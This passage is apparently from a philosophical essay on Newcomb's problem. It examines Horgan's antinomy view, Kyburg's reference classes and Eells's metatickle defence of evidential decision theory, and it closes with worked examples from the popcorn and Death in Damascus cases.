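Horgan soon stopped claiming that much for his argument. Horgan (2017), in *Essays on paradoxes*, reprints the 1981 article with two later ones. The first of these, "Newcomb's Problem: A Stalemate" (1985), sets out two arguments about what is in the agent's power when she is certain that the prediction is correct.

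The one-boxer argues that the agent can take one box or both but lacks the power to make the prediction false. She therefore has the power to get $1,000,000 by taking one box or $1,000 by taking both, but no power to get $1,001,000 or nothing. The two-boxer argues that the opaque box is already either full or empty. If it is full, the agent has the power to get $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, and if it is empty, $1,000 or nothing. Either way, she does better by taking both. Each argument depends on its own notion of power, and Horgan sees no neutral way to choose between them.

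Horgan still tries to make the one-boxer's notion more vivid. A hungry prisoner is due to die tomorrow, and the visible box contains a delicious meal. If the predictor foresaw that the prisoner would take only the other box, that box contains a note that will set him free; otherwise it is empty. The prisoner is certain that the prediction is correct. Horgan suspects that most two-boxers would "swallow hard and choose one box", even if they grumbled afterwards about irrationally missing a good meal. He may be right about what they would do, but fear of death could explain their choice just as well as a correct view of power, and a two-boxer who gave in might sincerely believe she had made a mistake.

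Lewis had called the dispute a standoff in 1981, after considering the two-boxers' favourite explanation of why they are poorer, which is that the predictor rewards irrationality. He asks whether one-boxers should at least agree that a good enough predictor could reward irrational people, whatever rationality turns out to be. He imagines a predictor who announces that he will leave the million only for people who make the choice that evidential theory calls irrational. If that choice is one-boxing, the announcement makes one-boxing excellent evidence of a million, so evidential theory recommends it after all. The same happens if the choice is two-boxing. If neither choice is irrational, the predictor never leaves the million, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 and one-boxing is irrational after all. Since every case leads to a contradiction, one-boxers can consistently deny that an agent could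 expect to be rewarded for irrationality, and can still see their wealth as a sign that they chose well.

Horgan's later article, "Newcomb's Problem Revisited" (2015), drops the counterfactuals and relies directly on act-independent knowledge. He argues that the agent may rationally disregard the outcomes in which she doesn't act as predicted, but he can't show that she must. He concludes that the problem is a "deep antinomy of practical reason", a conflict between principles that are each part of what it is to be rational. According to the publisher's summary of Horgan's *Essays on Paradoxes*, the conflict lies within the ordinary concept of practical rationality. Horgan remains a one-boxer because he would much rather regret leaving behind $1,000 that he knew was there than take both boxes and very probably regret being the kind of person whom the predictor expected to do so. He doesn't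 present this preference as proof that two-boxers are irrational.

If Horgan is right, nobody can give a genuine solution in Eells's sense, because neither argument contains a mistake. But a clash between two attractive principles may just mean that one of them needs a restriction. A student who uses dominance to justify not studying for an exam hasn't discovered an antinomy, since dominance doesn't apply where an act influences the outcome. A causal theorist would restrict conditional expected utility in a similar way, excluding cases where the act is merely evidence of something the agent can't affect. Eells denies that the principles conflict, so he doesn't need to restrict either one.

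## Kyburg's analysis and Eells's repair of it

One-boxers rely most on the probability that the million is there given that the agent takes one box, which they usually base on the predictor's record. Henry Kyburg's "Acts and Conditional Probabilities" (1980) concerns probabilities of this kind. If the agent has a good reason to use a different value, evidential decision theory might recommend two boxes without any change to its rule, which is the result Eells wanted.

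### Which record applies to the agent?

Kyburg held that probabilities should come from known frequencies, a theory he set out in *The Logical Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1974). To find the probability of a single event, a person places it in a group of similar cases, called a reference class, and uses the frequency in that group. The right group depends on what the person knows. An insurer who knows only that a customer is 40 can use the death rate for 40-year-olds, but should switch to the rate for 40-year-old smokers after learning that the customer smokes.

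Newcomb's agent is in a similar position. The predictor's record covers past players in general, but she knows much more about herself than that she is a player. She knows what she wants and believes, and that she is choosing freely after thinking it over. If many past players chose on impulse, the record could be accurate and still describe the wrong group. This argument is a reconstruction from Kyburg's general theory. By itself it shows only that the 90% figure may be wrong for her, not that the right figures favour two boxes.

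Frank Ramsey had already made a stronger claim about free choice, which Huttegger quotes: "any possible present volition of ours is (for us) irrelevant to any past event". On this view, other people may treat the agent's choice as a sign of what the predictor did, but she can't do so while she is choosing. If Ramsey is right, two-boxing follows immediately. But his claim needs a defence, because the agent seems to have excellent evidence that her choice and the earlier prediction are correlated. Eells offers a reason why that evidence should disappear for someone who is still deciding.

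### How self-knowledge removes the evidence

Eells doesn't say in his 1984 abstract what he changed in Kyburg's analysis. He most likely added his argument from *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), which explains why an agent's knowledge of herself should change her probabilities.

People call it the "tickle defence" because of a thought experiment. Suppose you feel a tickle in your left little finger exactly when the predictor has put the million in the box. Once you have noticed whether the tickle is there, your choice gives you no further evidence about the box. The tickle "screens off" the choice from the money, and you may as well take the extra $1,000. Real agents feel no such tickle, but Eells thought that a sophisticated agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires always screens off her choice in the same way. Philosophers call this knowledge a "metatickle".

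Eells's argument starts from the common cause of the choice and the prediction. He assumes that it affects a rational agent's choice only by giving her beliefs and desires that make one act look best, and that she believes this about herself. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, writes the argument out in symbols. Let C be the common cause, A the act, and T a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. Since C affects the act only through T,

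P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C)

Probabilistic independence is symmetrical, so if the agent knows T, her act is no evidence about C. The act was evidence about the box only because it was evidence about C. If S is the presence of the million, then

P(S | A and T) = P(S | T)

The million is now equally probable whichever act she chooses. Evidential decision theory therefore implies, as dominance does, that she should take both boxes.

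A numerical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there are two equally common states of mind. In one, people take one box 90% of the time, and the predictor fills the box 90% of the time. In the other, both figures are 10%. Within each state, the choice and the contents of the box are independent. 200 players would then divide as follows.

| | One box, full | One box, empty | Both boxes, full | Both boxes, empty |
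|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning towards one box (100 players) | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Leaning towards both (100 players) | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |

An agent who doesn't know her state should look at all 200 players. The box was full for 82 of the 100 who took it alone and for 18 of the 100 who took both, so one-boxing has an expected payoff of $820,000 and two-boxing $181,000.

If she knows that she leans towards one box, she should look only at the first row. The box was full for 81 of the 90 one-boxers and 9 of the 10 two-boxers, or 90% in each case. Taking one box therefore has an expected value of $900,000, and taking both has an expected value of $901,000. The second row gives $100,000 and $101,000. Taking both boxes is $1,000 better whichever way she leans, even though one-boxers did far better in the population as a whole.

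However, an agent who knows that she leans towards one box, and who follows Eells's reasoning, will take both. If everyone in the first row did the same, the figure of 90% taking one box would be wrong. The frequencies must therefore come mostly from people who didn't know their state or didn't reason as she does. This is Kyburg's worry about the reference class again, but it matters little here, because she doesn't need to know how probable the million is for people like her as long as her choice makes no difference to that probability.

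### What the common cause may affect

The example works only if the choice and the contents of the box are independent within each state. Suppose instead that, among the 100 people who lean towards one box, the box was full for 88 of the 90 one-boxers and only 2 of the 10 two-boxers. The predictor still filled 90 of the 100 boxes. But an agent who knows she is in this group would expect about $978,000 from one box and $201,000 from two, so knowing her state would not be enough to favor taking both.

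In his 1982 argument, Eells ruled this out by assuming that a common cause and its two effects form a "conjunctive fork", in which the effects are independent once the cause is known. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory* (1986), Eells and Sober defend evidential theory without that assumption. They conclude that the theory's presuppositions concern rational deliberation, not the nature of causality.

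One way to make this work, again a reconstruction, is to start from the agent's reasons. Something must distinguish the 90 one-boxers from the 10 two-boxers in the new example. If it is a belief or a desire, an agent who fully knows her own mind will know about it, and she should use a narrower group. If it is something else, her choice doesn't come entirely from her beliefs and desires, and Eells can say that his argument was never meant for her. This is a better foundation than a general principle about common causes, but it relies heavily on the claim that a rational agent's choices come only from her beliefs and desires.

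That claim is more plausible in the medical cases than in Newcomb's problem. If a gene causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes, a smoker can notice the liking. Players in Newcomb's problem all want money and may all believe the same things about the boxes. They differ in how they think one should choose, and a good predictor would surely look for that difference. Eells excluded this possibility. In a passage that Khan quotes, he assumes the agent believes that the common cause has no significant effect on which act is correct in light of her beliefs and desires, because her training and genetic make-up will have an "overwhelming" influence on her rationality.

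He could instead let the agent know her decision rule as well as her beliefs and desires. She would then be almost certain what she was going to do before she did it, so her act would add very little evidence. But even a little evidence can matter a great deal when the prize is a thousand times larger than the amount in the visible box.

### Agents who don't know their own minds

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter criticised the defence in "Where the Tickle Defence Goes Wrong" (1983), and Lewis had already responded to it in his 1981 paper. Lewis agreed that a fully rational agent could never face a Newcomb problem, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise partly rational people, who may not know how strong their beliefs and desires are or may be influenced by something besides them.

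The example with 200 players shows the size of the problem. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that she leans towards one box. Her probability of getting the million is then about 89.9% if she takes one box and 83.3% if she takes both. That difference is worth about $66,000, so evidential theory still recommends one box. At 99.9% the difference is worth about $7,000. Evidential theory recommends two-boxing only once she is about 99.986% sure of her own state of mind, and very few people know themselves that well.

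Eells recognised the problem and wrote, in a passage that Sobel quotes, that "it is desirable for a decision theory to be applicable to less sophisticated agents". Sobel suggests that this concern may be partly why Jeffrey, in 1981, tested each act on the supposition that the agent has finally decided on it. If she supposes that she has decided on one box, she should think the predictor foresaw the decision, so taking both would now look better and the decision to take one box fails the test.

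Jeffrey changed his mind because of a case that Bas van Fraassen suggested. Two prisoners must each decide whether to confess, and anything that would stop one of them from carrying out his decision would probably stop the other too. So even after a prisoner has decided, what he actually does is evidence about what the other does. The test favours silence, although Jeffrey was sure that confessing was right.

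Huttegger replies to Lewis that causal decision theory is demanding too, because its users must weigh all the relevant causal relationships, which can also be too hard for ordinary people. He thinks we should compare the best versions of the two theories and treat how well people can follow them as a separate question. He also cites Stalnaker's observation that beliefs about one's own beliefs can be unconscious, so self-knowledge doesn't require being able to describe one's mind.

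These are reasonable points about idealisation, but they don't make the theories equally demanding in Newcomb's problem. A causal theorist can be completely wrong about her own state of mind and about how likely the million is, and still see that taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more than taking one. An evidential theorist who is 99% sure of her state gets the opposite answer. So Lewis's objection is still a good one if a decision theory is supposed to guide real people.

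### Can deliberation produce the self-knowledge?

Even an ideal agent has to acquire her self-knowledge somehow. In 1982 Skyrms modelled how she might do this. The agent starts with some probability that she will take both boxes, then repeatedly raises or lowers it according to which act currently has the higher expected utility. Following Eells, Skyrms assumed that the agent's choice becomes weaker evidence as she grows more certain what she will do, and is no evidence when she is completely certain.

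The result is awkward for Eells. One-boxing has the higher expected value as long as it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001, because 0.001 × $1,000,000 is $1,000, the extra money from taking both boxes. An undecided agent therefore moves towards one box. As she does, this increase in probability shrinks, and when it reaches 0.001 the acts have equal value and she stops. Suppose, for illustration, that the increase is 3.2 × x × (1 − x), where x is her probability of taking both boxes. It is 0.8 when she is undecided (x = 0.5), and she stops when she is about 99.97% sure that she will take one box. In Skyrms's words, she is "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She becomes certain of two-boxing only if she was already almost certain of it at the start.

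Eells replied in "Metatickles and the Dynamics of Deliberation" (1984), a separate paper from "Newcomb's Many Solutions". He added the agent's sense of urgency to the model. As the time to act approaches, she avoids remaining undecided, and Eells argued that she then settles on both boxes. Huttegger objects that being in a hurry isn't part of an agent's preferences as evidential theory understands them, so Eells has in effect proposed a new theory. He also doubts that urgency alone would favour two boxes. An agent who is 99.97% sure she will take one box seems much closer to settling on that than on both. Eells could answer that she couldn't settle on one box, because if she became completely certain of taking it, her choice would no longer give her evidence about the prediction and two boxes would look better.

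Huttegger's model keeps Skyrms's rule for adjusting the probability of each act, but changes how the agent's choice stops being evidence about the million. The probabilities of the million given one box and given two boxes move towards each other as she deliberates, however sure she is about her choice. She doesn't stop deliberating just because the two acts have equal value at some moment, since she may still have more to learn about herself.

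Suppose the two probabilities start at 0.9 and 0.1 and move towards 0.5 at the same rate. The agent at first leans towards taking one box. When the probabilities reach 0.5005 and 0.4995, the acts are equally good, and after that she starts to lean towards taking both. By the end, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000, and she is certain that she will take both. Huttegger shows that this happens from a wide range of starting points and doesn't depend on the exact speed of either process. The probabilities don't have to meet at 0.5 either.

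This answers Skyrms, because Skyrms's agent stops deliberating while her choice is still evidence about the box, and Eells never said that deliberation should end there. But the model assumes that further deliberation keeps removing this evidence, which is the part of Eells's argument that most needed support. Huttegger accepts that deliberation won't always do this. If the agent thinks that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she can discover herself, her choice can remain evidence however long she deliberates, and she may end up taking one box.

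Huttegger says that an agent acts with "integrity" if her choice comes only from her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule that she accepts. The two theories can still conflict when she doubts that she is acting this way. He regards an agent with this doubt as not fully effective, and notes that such doubts are also a problem for a causal theorist, who may make the correct choice for the wrong reasons.

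This exception is hard to treat as minor, because many people who hear about a predictor with an astonishing record will suppose that he knows something about the players that they don't know about themselves. Huttegger himself says that this supposition needn't be irrational. His model makes Eells's solution more precise, but it leaves out one of the most natural ways to understand the original story.

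### A predictor who is never wrong

Teddy Seidenfeld's objection concerns an infallible predictor, the case in which Levi recommended one box. If the agent is certain that the prediction matches her choice, nothing she learns about her own mind can make her less certain. As long as she still regards both acts as possible, the probability of the million remains 1 if she takes one box and 0 if she takes both. Her beliefs and desires therefore can't screen off her choice from the money.

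Eells could reply that this accuracy must have a source. If the predictor reads the agent's state of mind and is never wrong, that state must completely determine what she does. Once she knows her state, one of the acts has probability zero, and its conditional expected utility is undefined on the ratio definition of conditional probability. The evidential theory then recommends neither taking one box nor taking both.

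He could also insist on a predictor who is merely very good, as in Nozick's original story. Suppose we change the 90% and 10% in the earlier example to 99.9% and 0.1%. The prediction then matches the choice about 99.8% of the time, and an agent who knows her state still does $1,000 better by taking both boxes. But her chance of being wrong about her state can be only about one in a million. In principle, the defence works for any accuracy short of perfection, but the more accurate the predictor, the better the agent must know her own state.

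### When neither act dominates

Sobel's popcorn problem is a more fundamental challenge because it applies even if Eells is right that deliberation removes the evidence. You are in a cinema and would love some popcorn, but you are nearly sure it has sold out. You also believe that the word "POPCORN" flashes on the screen, too quickly for you to notice, when and only when there is popcorn to buy. You are suggestible, and you are nearly sure you will go to the lobby only if the signal influences you.

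If there is popcorn, going is very good and staying in your seat is bad. If there isn't, going is very bad and staying is so-so, so neither act is better in both cases. Since there is probably no popcorn, Sobel thinks it is clearly rational to stay. But going would be excellent evidence that there is popcorn, so going has the higher conditional expected utility.

As an illustration, suppose the four outcomes are worth 10, −10, −5 and 0, and the probability of popcorn is 1% overall, 99% if you go and almost zero if you stay. Under evidential theory, going is worth 9.8 and staying about 0. Causal theory uses the overall 1% for both acts, so going is worth −9.8 and staying −0.05.

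Eells's process of repeated calculation makes matters worse. The first calculation favours going, so you become more confident that you will go, and therefore that there is popcorn. By the end you are nearly sure of both. Your choice is no longer evidence of anything, as Eells wanted, but you have persuaded yourself to walk to an empty counter. Even a causal theorist would tell you to go, using your final probabilities. Making the two theories agree isn't enough if you reach your final beliefs by wishful thinking.

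In *The Popcorn Problem* (1989), Eells argued that this is not a genuine counterexample. One possible reply, in the spirit of his earlier work, is that if you notice you are inclined to go because of a calculation, and feel no sudden desire for popcorn, you have no reason to think the signal has influenced you. Going would then no longer be evidence of popcorn, so you should stay in your seat.

That is a good answer to the story about the signal, but it doesn't work for another version Sobel mentions, in which the cinema's manager is a very reliable predictor who stocks popcorn according to how much he expects to sell. Such a manager could foresee that you would go because of a calculation, so knowing the reason for your inclination wouldn't remove the evidence.

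Sobel's *Defenses and conservative revisions of evidential decision theories* (1988) extended the criticism by arguing that ideal followers of the two theories would also hope for different things in some cases where they aren't the ones acting. For example, if you watch a friend play Newcomb's game, her self-knowledge gives you no information about what is in the box, so her taking one box would still be good news to you. If a theory of choice should fit with a theory of what to hope for, Eells's argument is incomplete.

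Khan uses Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus problem to find a related limit in Huttegger's model. Tereza can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who reliably predicts people's movements, will be waiting in the city where he predicts she will be. Surviving is worth 10 and dying 0, and fleeing subtracts 1 from either value. Leaning towards either city gives her evidence that she should go to the other. According to James Joyce's version of causal theory, if the prediction is 99% reliable, she should use a chance device that makes her flee with probability 0.474.

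Let s be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if Tereza stays, and f the probability that he is there if she flees. Staying is worth 10s and fleeing is worth 9 − 10f, so they are equal when s + f = 0.9. Khan considers a natural version of Huttegger's process in which s and f move towards each other by equal amounts, which leaves their sum unchanged. If the sum starts above 0.9, Tereza becomes certain that she will stay, and if it starts below, certain that she will flee. With a 99% reliable prediction, s is 0.01 and f is 0.99, so the sum is 1 and she stays. She would reach Joyce's answer only if her deliberation followed a very particular path, and Khan sees no good reason to expect that.

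In Newcomb's problem the path doesn't matter, because taking two boxes is better whenever the choice makes little enough difference to the probability of the million. In the Damascus case, removing the evidence doesn't settle which act is better. Eells's strategy therefore relies on dominance more than a general defence of evidential decision theory should.
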